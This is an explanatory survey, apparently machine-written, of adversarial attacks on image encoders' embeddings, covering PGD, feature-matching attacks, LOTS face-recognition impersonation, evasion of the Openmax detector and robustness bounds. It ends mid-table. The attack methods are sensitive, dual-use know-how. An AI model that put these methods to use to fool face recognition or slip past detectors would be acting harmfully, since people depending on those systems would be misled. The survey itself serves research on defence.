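# Adversarial attacks on a model's embedding rather than its classifier, and which defences reach them

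## Encoders, embeddings and why an attack on the embedding needs no classifier

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning system gives a wrong answer about it. Attackers usually look for a change that makes one particular classifier choose the wrong label. But many AI systems now have two parts, an encoder and a head, which different people often build. The encoder is a neural network that turns an input, such as a photograph, into a list of numbers called an embedding. The head is whatever a developer puts on top of the embedding, such as a classifier, a segmenter that outlines the objects in a picture, a search tool that ranks pictures by similarity, or a language model that answers questions about them. An attacker can choose a change for its effect on the embedding, without using any head. The altered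 input can then mislead heads that the attacker has never seen, including ones that didn't exist when the attacker made it.

Encoders are expensive to train because they need very large datasets, so developers commonly download a public one and train only a small head for their own task. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) note in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* that classification, segmentation, depth estimation, image retrieval and question answering can all share one public encoder. Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, similarly divide such systems into a large stage shared by many applications and a small stage specific to each one. A weakness in the shared stage can therefore affect every product that uses it.

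### A head on an encoder

If x is the input, f the encoder and g the head, then the embedding is f(x) and the whole system computes g(f(x)). In the public DINOv2 family of image encoders, the smallest model produces an embedding of 384 numbers and the largest produces 1,536. The only information the head receives about the image is its embedding.

The simplest useful head is linear. It gives each class j a score, w_j · f(x) + b_j, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding plus a constant, and picks the class with the highest score. A linear probe is a linear head trained while the encoder stays frozen. Researchers use linear probes to judge how good an encoder is, and these probes are the easiest heads to analyse mathematically.

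### What the attacker has, and what the attacker may change

The attacker has the encoder's architecture and weights (white-box access), and so can compute f(x) and its gradient, which gives the response of each number in the embedding to a small change in each pixel. The attacker has no access to the head and cannot even send it test queries. *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels* (Petrov and Kwiatkowska, 2022) describes an impersonation attack under these conditions: a private classifier runs on a public encoder, and the attacker adjusts a photograph of a cat until its embedding resembles that of a dog. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines a white-box attacker as one with complete access to the target model and a black-box attacker as one who can only observe its outputs. Neither category quite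 fits an attacker who has complete access to the encoder and none to the head.

The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), limits how far the attacker may change the input. Under the most common rule, no colour value of any pixel may change by more than ε. Pulfer and colleagues set ε to 8/255, so each value on a scale from 0 to 255 can change by at most 8. Petrov and Kwiatkowska used budgets of 0.05 and 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, which are about 13 and 26 on the 0 to 255 scale. The budget is only a rough measure of whether a person would notice the change, and success rates under different budgets are not directly comparable.

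To find a good perturbation within the budget, most of the work in this field uses projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard method. It repeats one update:

x_new = Π( x_old + α · sign(gradient of the objective at x_old) )

The attacker computes which direction to move each pixel value to raise the objective, moves every value by a small step α in that direction, and then applies the projection Π, which pulls any value outside the budget back to the budget's edge. To lower an objective, the attacker subtracts the step. Runs usually begin at a random point within the budget. Taking a single large step instead of many small ones gives the fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack.

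PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, but experimental evidence suggests that it comes close. When Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images, the runs ended at different perturbations but very similar values of the objective. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. A stronger perturbation may therefore still exist when PGD fails, although a successful attack does prove a weakness.

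### Two objectives

PGD works the same way whatever quantity the attacker chooses to raise or lower. An output-level attack uses the loss L, which measures how badly the head's output fits a given label, while an embedding-level attack uses a distance d between two embeddings.

| | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Output-level | Raise L(g(f(x')), y), where y is the correct label | Lower L(g(f(x')), c), where c is a label the attacker chose |
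| Embedding-level | Raise d(f(x'), f(x)), the distance from the original embedding | Lower d(f(x'), f(t)), the distance to the embedding of an input t the attacker chose |

The head g appears only in the upper row. An attacker needs the head, or a good imitation of it, to compute the gradient of an output-level objective, while the distances in the lower row require only the encoder and no labels. The term "classifier-agnostic" describes this property, though the whole computation still depends on the encoder.

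Petrov and Kwiatkowska made ordinary PGD label-free by replacing the classification loss with a distance and leaving the rest unchanged. The untargeted version has to begin with a small random change to the image, because the distance from the original embedding starts at zero, its lowest possible value, where the gradient gives no direction to follow. Salman and colleagues use half the squared Euclidean distance. Pulfer and colleagues use cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors. They first subtract the average embedding of a set of training images, because the embeddings of some encoders are not centred on zero and their raw directions carry little information. The targeted objective is older than the untargeted one and goes back to a 2016 experiment on the inner layers of image classifiers.

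It may seem odd that a barely visible change could carry an embedding all the way to that of an unrelated picture. Salman and colleagues explain it with a local approximation. For a small change Δ to the input,

f(x + Δ) ≈ f(x) + JΔ

where J, the Jacobian, is the table of all the rates at which the numbers in the embedding respond to the pixels. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, and a small encoder may compress them into 384. Most directions of change in the picture therefore have almost no effect on the embedding, at least locally, and large visible differences can leave it where it was. Along a few other directions the embedding moves fast. The gradient of the matching objective finds those directions, since it equals the remaining gap f(x') − f(t) multiplied by the transpose of J. Having 150,528 values to adjust and only 384 to match makes a solution plausible,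 but it does not ensure that one lies within the budget. That is a matter for experiment.

In the literature on language models, "embedding-space attack" usually has another meaning, which is changing a model's internal vectors directly. A language model first looks up a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word). In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023), the attacker optimises those vectors themselves, which requires full access to the model and produces vectors that correspond to no word. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023) does the same with the vectors just after the lookup. The defence paper *MixAT* (2025) calls this family "continuous attacks". They are a different threat from the embedding-level attacks discussed here. Someone who uploads a photograph to a service controls only the photograph, so they can't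 change the model's internal vectors directly. An embedding-level attack changes only the input, and the encoder computes the altered embedding as usual.

### Matching embeddings

Suppose the attacker finds an x' within the budget for which f(x') = f(t) exactly. Then for any head g,

g(f(x')) = g(f(t))

because g receives identical numbers in both cases. The argument uses nothing about g. The head can be linear or a large language model, it can have two classes or ten thousand, and its developer can have trained it on any data whatever. If the head involves random choices, x' and t produce the same probabilities in place of the same answer. A second input that does not depend on the picture makes no difference either: a question-answering model that sees pictures only through f responds to x' and t alike when the question is the same.

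Real attacks leave some distance between f(x') and f(t), and then the head matters. For a linear head it is possible to work out how much. Let a be the class the head gives to t. The margin of a over another class j is the difference between their scores at f(t). Moving from f(t) to f(x') changes that difference by (w_a − w_j) · (f(x') − f(t)). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, such a product can never exceed the length of one vector times the length of the other. The head must therefore give x' the class a whenever, for every other class j,

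margin of a over j > ‖w_a − w_j‖ · ‖f(x') − f(t)‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. In words, the classifier makes the same decision on x' as on t if t's margin exceeds the length of the weight difference multiplied by the remaining distance.

Dividing the margin by ‖w_a − w_j‖ gives the distance from f(t) to the boundary where the head switches from a to j. Any embedding closer to f(t) than the smallest of these distances gets t's answer. The attacker does not know that smallest distance for an unseen head, so it makes sense to bring the embedding as close to f(t) as the budget allows. An embedding farther away may still get t's answer if it lies on the right side of the boundary, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

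### A worked example

In a simple example, each embedding has only two numbers, z1 and z2. The source picture, a cat, has the embedding (1, 0), and the target picture, a dog, has (0, 1). Head A computes the score z1 − z2, head B computes 2z1 − z2, and each outputs "cat" when its score is positive. Head C outputs "animal" when z1 + z2 is above 0.5.

| Embedding | Head A | Head B | Head C |
|---|---|---|---|
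| Source (1, 0) | 1.00, cat | 2.00, cat | 1.00, animal |
| Target (0, 1) | −1.00, not cat | −1.00, not cat | 1.00, animal |
| Output-level attack on A, stopped at (0.49, 0.51) | −0.02, not cat | 0.47, cat | 1.00, animal |
| Embedding-level attack, reaching (0.05, 0.95) | −0.90, not cat | −0.85, not cat | 1.00, animal |

The output-level attack stops as soon as head A's prediction changes, at a score of −0.02. Head B has a different boundary and still predicts "cat". The embedding-level attack, which is computed without using either head, continues towards the target and crosses both boundaries on the way.

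The margin bound gives the same result. With a single score, the margin is the size of the score at the target, which is 1 for both A and B, and the weight difference is the head's weight vector. Its length is √2 for A and √5 for B, so the radius around the target is 0.71 for A and 0.45 for B. The output-level attack ends 0.69 away from the target, just inside A's radius and well outside B's. The embedding-level attack ends 0.07 away, inside both.

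An output-level attack can also carry over to other heads. If the attacker had kept lowering A's score along the same line, B's answer would have changed once the embedding passed (0.33, 0.67). But A's answer had already changed by then, and the objective didn't include B, so an attacker who wanted the smallest possible change would have had no reason to continue.

Head C correctly answers "animal" in every row because the source and target are both animals, so moving the source's embedding to the target's doesn't change the answer. The attack makes each head give the target's answer, which may still be correct for the source. An attacker who wants to mislead a particular kind of product therefore has to pick a target that differs from the source in a way that matters to that product.

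### Where the argument stops

The attack most often fails because the match is poor. Petrov and Kwiatkowska measure the match as the distance remaining to the target embedding divided by the starting distance. In the worked example, this ratio is 5%. For the seven encoders they tested that had no adversarial training, the median ratio after 50 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.05 was between 21% and 44%. At these distances, the exact-match argument no longer applies, and whether a head's output changes depends on its margins.

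The argument also assumes that the head's only information about the picture is the vector that the attacker matched. Many current encoders are vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and output a class token, which is one vector for the whole picture, and a patch token for each patch. A classifier may need only the class token, but a segmenter needs the patch tokens, so Pulfer and colleagues built separate versions of their attack for the class token, the patch tokens and both together. Matching the class token does not guarantee the same output from a head that also uses the patch tokens, vectors from earlier layers or a second encoder.

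If a developer retrains the encoder, the match may disappear, because the attack established f(x') = f(t) only for the old f. Pulfer and colleagues found that their perturbations lost most of their effect after full fine-tuning, which updates all of the encoder's weights, but kept most of it after LoRA, a cheaper method that trains only small added matrices. Any processing before the encoder is also part of f, so a service that resizes every upload runs a slightly different function from the one the attacker optimised against. Pulfer and colleagues acknowledge that their perturbations do not hold up well under resizing or flipping.

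Untargeted attacks have weaker theoretical support, because an embedding can move a long way without affecting a given head. A linear head responds only to the part of a shift that lies along its weight differences. In the worked example, moving the source from (1, 0) to (3, 2) covers twice the distance between source and target, yet head A's score stays at 1 and head B's rises from 2 to 4, so head B classifies the picture as a cat more firmly than before. Large untargeted shifts in a high-dimensional embedding may well disturb most heads in practice, but this would need to be measured.

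### What an exact match rules out for defenders

If f(x') = f(t), every head treats x' as it treats t, so replacing the head, training a larger one, or taking a vote among ten does not stop the attack. A detector that examines embeddings for signs of tampering is mathematically another head, so it can flag x' only if it also flags the untouched picture t.

Training the head on perturbed inputs fails for the same reason. The developer would add x' to the training data with the label "cat", while t is already there with the label "dog". Their embeddings are identical, so no function of the embedding can label both pictures correctly. Because the encoder loses the information that distinguishes them, a defence against an exact match must either change the encoder so that it gives the two pictures different embeddings, or examine the input itself, the encoder's earlier layers, or the output of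 another model.

If the match is only approximate, a detector could in principle use the remaining distance between the perturbed picture's embedding and t, for instance if perturbed inputs tend to fall where natural pictures rarely do. But it would have to respond to differences as small as that distance, and may then raise false alarms on ordinary pictures whose embeddings lie near t. Untargeted attacks are easier to detect this way, because an attacker who pushes an embedding as far as possible from its starting point has no reason to end up where the embeddings of natural pictures usually lie.

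### How an encoder's robustness limits the damage to a linear head

The margin bound also works in the defender's favour. Instead of asking whether f(x') has come close enough to f(t), a defender can ask whether it has stayed close enough to f(x). Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, prove that a linear head keeps its decision on x under every perturbation within the budget if the embedding never moves further than

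the smallest value, over all other classes j, of (margin of x over j) / ‖w_y − w_j‖

where y is the class the head gives to x. The inequality is the same as before with x in place of t, and so is the proof by Cauchy–Schwarz.

Their other theorem concerns the average loss over many inputs. For each of n sample inputs, take the largest movement of the embedding that the budget permits, and average these movements. Nern and colleagues call the result the adversarial sensitivity score. It requires no labels, so a developer can compute it before choosing a task. With probability at least 1 − ρ,

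adversarial loss − clean loss ≤ L(W) · C1 · (sensitivity score) + C2 · √( ln(2/ρ) / 2n )

L(W) measures the size of the head's weights. C1 limits how fast the loss can change with the scores, and C2 is the largest value the loss can take. The last term covers the error from using a finite sample and shrinks as n grows.

This result requires a linear head and a loss that is bounded and has a maximum rate of change. Softmax cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, has a maximum rate of change, with C1 = 2, but it is bounded only if the scores are. The n inputs must be independent draws from the data, and the system must be fixed beforehand and not fitted to those inputs. Nern and colleagues also give a version for one fixed dataset, which drops both the bound on the loss and the sampling term. They leave open the case of a non-linear head and make no prediction for an encoder that the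 developer later updates.

To test the theorems, they froze two publicly available encoders that other researchers had trained on perturbed images, then trained linear probes for three tasks: CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object), Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and Intel Image (landscapes and buildings). They attacked with PGD, at a budget of 8/255 for the encoder trained on CIFAR-100 and 1/255 for the one trained on ImageNet, so the upper and lower halves of the table are not directly comparable.

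| Encoder trained on | Task | Sensitivity score | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Images that meet the margin condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 84% | 56.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 1.05 | 78.5% | 56.8% | 26.3% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92% | 16% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 87% | 0% | 0% |
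| ImageNet | Intel Image | 2.75 | 91.2% | 85.3% | 56.2% |

Every image that met the condition kept its label under attack, as the theorem guarantees. Many images that did not meet it also kept theirs, so the condition is conservative. On CIFAR-10 with the CIFAR-100 encoder, fewer than a third of the images that kept their label met the condition.

However, these measurements do not certify robustness. The theorem depends on the largest possible movement of the embedding, which Nern and colleagues estimated with 20 steps of PGD, a method that can only underestimate it. A guarantee needs a proven upper bound on the movement. Under the theorem, a small sensitivity score implies a small loss of robustness, but a large score does not prove that a head is fragile, because the embedding may be moving in directions that do not change the head's output.

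The lower half of the table also shows that an encoder's robustness depends partly on the pictures it receives. The ImageNet encoder, which had already been made robust, had a sensitivity score of 1.27 on ImageNet pictures. On enlarged pictures of clothing it scored 53.2, and the probe built on it got nothing right under attack. A developer who reuses a robust encoder therefore cannot assume it will stay robust on pictures that differ from its training data.

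Because of the factor L(W), it seems the head's developer could improve robustness by keeping the weights small. When Nern and colleagues added a penalty on large weights, the gap between clean and adversarial loss on CIFAR-10 with the CIFAR-100 encoder fell from 0.74 to 0.46. It is less certain that the penalty makes the head's decisions more robust. Halving all the weights of a linear head halves its margins along with the weight differences, so the distance to the boundary stays the same and the same perturbations change the same labels. A penalty helps decisions only if it also moves the boundary to a better place, and the loss figures alone do not show whether it did.

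Fine-tuning the whole encoder changes its sensitivity score, so the old score predicts little. With the CIFAR-100 encoder, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 42.2% for the linear probe and 3.9% after full fine-tuning on ordinary images. With the ImageNet encoder, fine-tuning raised accuracy under attack from about 16% to 38.4%. A developer who updates the encoder has to measure its robustness again.

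## Making one image's features match another's: the 2016 experiment

The targeted embedding-level attack began as an experiment on ordinary image classifiers. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) picked an inner layer of a trained classifier and altered a picture until that layer's activations (the numbers it outputs) resembled those for an unrelated picture. The layer's activations are the embedding, and the layers after it are the head. Sabour and colleagues call these altered pictures feature adversaries, and they call pictures made by an output-level attack label adversaries.

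### The procedure

The attacker starts with a source image I_s and a guide image I_g, which supplies the activations to imitate. If φ_k(I) stands for the activations of image I at layer k, the attacker solves

minimise ‖φ_k(I) − φ_k(I_g)‖² over images I, subject to ‖I − I_s‖∞ < δ

Sabour and colleagues limited how much each pixel could change. They usually set this limit, δ, to 10 on the scale from 0 to 255, and raised it only for layers near the input, which are harder to match.

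The experiment used L-BFGS-B, an optimiser that estimates the objective's curvature from recent gradients and keeps each variable within a fixed interval. Here, each pixel value had to stay within δ of its original value. L-BFGS-B serves the same purpose as PGD but takes more computation.

Most of the experiments used CaffeNet, a classifier trained on labelled photographs from 1,000 ImageNet classes. Its FC7 layer, the last before the class scores, reduces a picture's 154,587 pixel values to 4,096 activations.

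### Labels, distances and neighbours

The first test matched FC7 features for 100 random source–guide pairs, with δ set to 10. CaffeNet assigned the guide's label to 95% of the altered images and the source's label to none, although the objective doesn't include labels. AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG CNN-S and two networks trained partly or entirely on images of places each assigned the guide's label to 97–100% of the altered images.

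The pictures worked less well on networks other than the one used to make them. On average, the other networks misclassified 54% of the pictures, but usually not as the guide's class.

These networks date from 2012 to 2015, but later work has studied modern encoders. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) applies the same kind of matching objective to CLIP, which embeds pictures and captions in a shared space. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports high success rates for a task-agnostic attack on attention-based encoders.

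Sabour and colleagues also measured how close the match was, using over 20,000 pairs for FC7 and 2,000 for larger layers. With δ at 5, the attack brought the distance to the guide below 80% of its starting value in 99.9% of the FC7 pairs. At δ = 10, the remaining distance averaged 12% of the starting value. Petrov and Kwiatkowska's larger ratios came from different encoders and a different optimiser, so the two results are hard to compare directly. All of Sabour and colleagues' pairs combine just 20 source images with a large set of guides, so their results are better evidence that the attack works across many guides than across many sources.

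Distances can be misleading when some regions of the embedding space are more crowded than others, so Sabour and colleagues also compared neighbours. For 100 pairs on each network, they found the three natural images closest to the altered picture and the three closest to the guide. On CaffeNet, the two sets were identical in 71% of cases and shared at least two images in 95%. On the other networks, they were identical in 72% to 91%.

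They also ranked the altered picture and the guide among the images of the guide's class by average distance to their three nearest neighbours, a measure of how crowded each one's surroundings are. The median difference between their ranks was under 6 percentage points on every network.

### Two tests for outliers

An altered picture could be close to its guide and still be recognisable as unnatural, for instance if it lay in a direction where natural images never occur. Sabour and colleagues ran two tests for this. For each guide, they randomly chose 15 of its 20 nearest neighbours as reference points. They scored the altered picture against these points and, for comparison, did the same for the other five close neighbours and the neighbours ranked 41st to 50th.

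The first test uses probabilistic principal component analysis, which fits a flat surface with Gaussian noise around it to the reference points and so assigns a likelihood to any position. After moving the centre of this model to g, Sabour and colleagues computed

ΔL(z) = log-likelihood of z − log-likelihood of g

The score can't exceed zero, and a value near zero means the local model explains z well. The altered images fitted the model well at both FC7 and an earlier layer, Pool5. The pattern was similar whether or not the guide was one of the network's training images, so memorised training images do not seem to be the cause.

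The second test does not assume that the neighbours lie near a flat surface. It compares the directions in which the k reference points x_i lie, as seen from z and from g:

Ω(z, g) = (1/k) · Σ ⟨x_i − z, x_i − g⟩ / ( ‖x_i − z‖ · ‖x_i − g‖ )

Each term is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so Ω equals 1 when every reference point lies in the same direction from z as from g. From a point far outside the group, all the reference points would lie in roughly one direction, so that point would have a lower Ω. The results closely resembled those of the first test, and Sabour and colleagues concluded that the altered pictures are inliers, meaning their activations look like those of natural images.

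Both tests partly measure the success of the attack itself. A point exactly at g scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second, so any attack that gets close enough to the guide will do well on both. The results still suggest that a detector using only the matched layer would have little evidence to work with, but Sabour and colleagues did not train such a detector and left open whether one could work. A second encoder may also reveal signs of an attack that the first does not. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) reports that attacks on other classifiers measurably shift a picture's CLIP embedding.

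### How feature adversaries differ from label adversaries

For comparison, Sabour and colleagues made label adversaries with an older method that searches for a small perturbation producing a chosen wrong label. These images also fooled the classifier, but their activations were not close to those of any natural image. A Gaussian model centred on the nearest natural neighbour fit their activations poorly, and the density of activations around that neighbour was a poor guide to the density around the altered image.

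The two kinds also differ in earlier layers. Many units in these networks output exactly zero for a given picture, so we can compare which units are active for the source and for the altered version. The table gives the number of units active for both pictures as a share of those active for either.

| CaffeNet layer | Feature adversary | Label adversary |
|---|---|---|
| C1 (nearest the input) | 78% | 94% |
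| C3 | 60% | 85% |
| C5 | 33% | 70% |
| FC7 | 12% | 39% |

In the three convolutional layers (C1, C3 and C5), the proportion of active units changed by no more than about two percentage points. A feature adversary therefore switches off many of the source's units and switches on a similar number of others, while a label adversary keeps more of the source's pattern. Some of this difference may come from the size of the perturbation, because the older method searches for the smallest change that produces the wrong label, whereas feature matching can use the largest perturbation allowed to get closer to the guide.

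A single gradient step did not produce the inlier property. When Sabour and colleagues applied the fast gradient sign method to the feature-matching objective, the resulting images fitted the local Gaussian model less well than the fully optimised ones.

Given the overlap in early layers, a defence could check the layers below the matched one. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, proposed finding the training images with the closest activations at every layer and checking whether their labels support the network's prediction. If the neighbours are cats in the lower layers and dogs in the upper ones, the prediction "dog" gets a low credibility score. They report that adaptive attacks often had to change what the picture showed before the method changed its answer. The defence can use the lower layers even when the match at one layer is exact, but it requires access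 to the encoder's inner layers.

### Why such small changes are enough

One explanation for adversarial examples at the time was that neural networks are too linear, so many tiny pixel changes add up to a large change in the output. Sabour and colleagues tested whether this also explains feature adversaries. They replaced the network with its linear approximation at the source, φ(I_s) + J(I − I_s), where J is the Jacobian, and found the best perturbation for that approximation. The resulting distance to the guide never fell below 80% of its starting value. With the real network, the attack cut the distance to 50% or less at every layer from the second convolutional layer upwards, given a large enough budget. The Jacobian at the source therefore does not predict where a full attack ends up, and the optimiser has to recompute the gradient as the image changes.

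Training mattered less to the attack than one might expect. Sabour and colleagues repeated the attack on untrained copies of CaffeNet with random weights. The table shows the average distance remaining to the guide, as a share of the starting distance. Orthonormal weights are random weights adjusted to be mutually perpendicular and of equal length.

| Layer and weights | δ = 5 | δ = 10 | δ = 15 | δ = 25 |
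|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC7, trained | 32% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| FC7, random orthonormal | 34% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| FC7, ordinary random | 52% | 26% | 13% | 4% |
| Conv2, trained | 79% | 66% | 57% | 45% |

Trained and orthonormal weights gave nearly identical results, which suggests that the architecture itself makes matching possible. The number of activations in a layer does not reliably predict how hard the layer is to match. Conv2 has 186,624 activations and the next layer, Norm2, has 43,264, yet the average remaining distance in the trained network was 66% for both at δ = 10.

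The attack did not always succeed. On some small or hand-drawn images, Sabour and colleagues had to raise the budget until traces of the guide became visible. The attack also often failed at FC7 on a copy of CaffeNet fine-tuned to recognise photographic styles. They suggest that fine-tuning had distorted the general-purpose representation, so distance at FC7 was no longer a useful measure. Matching the class scores one layer later worked readily, so that copy was still vulnerable.

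### LOTS: matching any chosen vector

Other researchers soon turned feature matching into a general tool. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) lists it among the attacks in a public software library, with the layer as a setting. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, replaced L-BFGS with a simpler procedure, layerwise origin-target synthesis (LOTS). At each step the attacker computes

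η = gradient of ½ ‖t − f(x)‖² with respect to x

and then subtracts η, divided by its largest absolute entry, from the picture. No pixel value moves by more than one level per step. The steps continue until the match is good enough for the attacker's purpose. There is no fixed budget, so Rozsa and colleagues measured visibility afterwards with a score for perceptual similarity. The target t can be any vector, including one that belongs to no single picture.

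Rozsa and colleagues used this freedom to attack face recognition. Face recognition systems often discard a network's classification layer and compare faces by the distance between their embeddings. The researchers built a template for each of 2,622 people by averaging the embeddings of up to 50 photographs. A new photograph matched a person if the distance between its embedding and that person's template was below a threshold. They set the threshold so that one in a thousand comparisons between different people would wrongly pass.

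They then altered one photograph of each of twelve people, six of whom were not in the dataset, to impersonate everyone in it. The attack successfully impersonated every identity on the two systems that used distances, one Euclidean and one based on cosine similarity. On the complete classifier it succeeded for about 98% of identities, generally with slightly more visible changes. Rozsa and colleagues concluded that systems built on embeddings are easier to attack than the classifier. But this comparison depends on the threshold, because a stricter one would have forced the altered faces closer to the templates. They expected the attack to work at a stricter threshold too, but did not know whether the changes would stay imperceptible.

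### Openmax

An obvious response to adversarial examples is to let the head reject unfamiliar inputs. The usual output layer, Softmax, turns class scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so some known class always gets the highest probability. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, proposed Openmax, which adds an "unknown" class. For each known class, Openmax stores the average vector of class scores over correctly classified training images and a statistical model of how far those images' scores lie from the average. If a new image's scores lie too far from the averages of its highest-scoring classes, Openmax moves probability from those classes to "unknown".

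Openmax works against crude attacks because the scores of natural images follow patterns. A photograph of a great white shark also produces fairly high scores for other sharks, and an attack that raises only one score breaks the pattern. Bendale and Boult hoped that an image that also matched the pattern in the other 999 classes' scores would usually look to a person like its assigned class. They acknowledged that Openmax would miss attacks between similar classes, such as two kinds of shark.

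In *Adversarial Robustness*, Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017) tested that hope on GoogLeNet with a version of LOTS that alters the vector of class scores. The target was either an artificial vector, with 100 for the desired class and −100 for every other class, or the class average that Openmax stores. For each of eight photographs, they targeted all 999 wrong classes. The table gives the range of success rates across the photographs.

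| Output layer | Artificial target | Class-average target |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 99.3–100% | 96.9–100% |
| Openmax | 64.5–91.0% | 97.2–100% |

Openmax blocked a substantial share of attacks that used the artificial target and almost none that used the class averages. Results were similar for four unrecognisable images, two of them pure noise. In a statistical test that combined success with visibility, the two output layers differed clearly under the artificial target (p < 0.00001) but not under the class averages (p = 0.741). The study covers only twelve images and one network, but the success rates suggest that Openmax offers little, if any, protection against attacks using class averages.

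This was an adaptive attack, and it used more knowledge than a purely embedding-level attack would. It took its targets from the defence's own stored averages and stopped each run as soon as the output layer gave the desired class. Rozsa and colleagues conjecture that averages over a few arbitrary, correctly classified images would work equally well as targets, but they did not test this. An attacker without access to the output layer would also need another stopping rule, such as one based on the remaining distance to the target.

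## Attacking a public encoder beneath a private classifier

An attacker without access to the output layer cannot tell when an altered image has started to fool the classifier. Petrov and Kwiatkowska tested how often attacks succeed under this condition when a private classifier is built on a public encoder.

### The impersonation test

The test used Assira, a collection of 25,000 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs. A linear probe trained on ImageNet stood in for the private classifier. For each encoder, Petrov and Kwiatkowska kept only the photographs that the probe classified correctly, then paired cats with dogs. In each pair, they altered the cat's picture to bring its embedding close to the dog's, did the same in the other direction, and gave both altered pictures to the probe. The success rate is the share of altered pictures that fooled the probe, averaged over the two directions.

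The attack never used the probe, but the conditions still favoured the attacker because the probe ran on the same encoder the attacker had downloaded.

### PGD without labels

Petrov and Kwiatkowska call their label-free attack unsupervised projected gradient descent (U-PGD). It lowers the distance when targeted and raises it when untargeted. The distance is usually Euclidean, and every run starts from a random point within the perturbation budget.

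For most of the measurements, the step size α was 0.001, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Ten such steps can move a value by at most 0.01 from its random starting point, although the budget was 0.05 or 0.10. A 5-step or 10-step attack is therefore much weaker than its budget allows, and most of the perturbation may be random noise. The small step size probably also explains why doubling the budget to 0.10 made the 50-step targeted attack slightly less effective on all seven ResNet-based encoders without adversarial training. Fifty steps can move a value by only 0.05, so the larger budget mainly made the starting point noisier.

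### Measuring success without labels

An attack on a classifier succeeds when the label changes, but an embedding has no label. Raw distances are not comparable between encoders either, because one encoder's embeddings may contain larger numbers. Researchers had usually measured an attack's success by training a classifier and counting its mistakes. Petrov and Kwiatkowska objected that labels tie the result to one task and can be incomplete or misleading, so they proposed measures that use only distances between embeddings.

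Three of the measures apply to untargeted attacks. The *universal quantile* is the share of pairs of unrelated, unaltered pictures whose embeddings are no further apart than those of the altered picture and its original. At 50%, the altered picture is as far from its original as a typical unrelated picture would be. *Breakaway risk* is the probability that a randomly chosen other picture is closer to the altered picture than the original is. *Nearest-neighbour accuracy* is the share of altered pictures whose closest unaltered picture is still their own original.

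Breakaway risk can be tiny even when nearest-neighbour accuracy is zero. In a collection of a million pictures, a breakaway risk of 0.25% means that on average about 2,500 pictures are closer to the altered picture than its original is, and it takes only one to displace the original as nearest neighbour.

For targeted attacks, the *relative quantile* is the remaining distance to the target divided by the starting distance. *Overlap risk* involves two pictures, each altered to imitate the other. Suppose they are a cat and a dog. They overlap if the altered dog ends up closer to the original cat than the altered cat does. Overlap risk is the share of random pairs for which this happens. The *adversarial margin* shows by how much:

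margin = (distance from original cat to altered dog − distance from original cat to altered cat) / (distance from original cat to original dog)

A negative margin means overlap. For example, the embeddings could lie on a line, with the original cat at 0 and the original dog at 10.

| | Altered dog | Altered cat | Relative quantiles | Adversarial margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile encoder | 4 | 7 | 40% and 30% | (4 − 7) / 10 = −30%, overlap |
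| Sturdier encoder | 8 | 2 | 80% and 80% | (8 − 2) / 10 = 60%, no overlap |

In both rows, the margin equals the sum of the two relative quantiles minus 100%. When the embeddings do not lie on a line, the triangle inequality makes that difference an upper limit on the margin. Overlap is therefore certain whenever the two relative quantiles add up to less than 100%.

Petrov and Kwiatkowska address the objection that overlap between two nearly identical pictures is harmless. They argue that such pairs are rare in a varied collection, and that an altered picture should in any case stay closest to its own original, since a person cannot tell the two apart. The second argument depends on the change being invisible, which is doubtful at a budget of 0.10.

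### Encoders without adversarial training

The main comparison covers seven encoders that all use ResNet50, a convolutional network with 50 layers. Six learned from unlabelled pictures, and the seventh is an ordinary classifier with its last layer removed. Petrov and Kwiatkowska computed the distance measures on 1,000 pictures, or 1,000 pairs, from PASS, a collection of photographs without people. The table reports these measures at a budget of 0.05.

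| Encoder | Universal quantile, 5 steps | Breakaway risk | Overlap risk | Relative quantile, 50 steps | Impersonation success, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, with labels | 98.7% | 0.120% | 92.5% | 27.4% | 89.9% |
| PixPro | 14.4% | 0.190% | 39.7% | 37.6% | 86.7% |
| AMDIM | 81.3% | 0.414% | 34.3% | 44.3% | 91.0% |
| SimCLR | 43.7% | 0.039% | 45.6% | 36.4% | 88.6% |
| SimSiam | 72.6% | 0.146% | 40.7% | 28.1% | 80.6% |
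| MOCO, non-semantic negatives | 46.8% | 0.211% | 93.5% | 22.2% | 85.6% |
| MOCOv2 | 65.1% | 0.254% | 91.8% | 20.5% | 76.4% |

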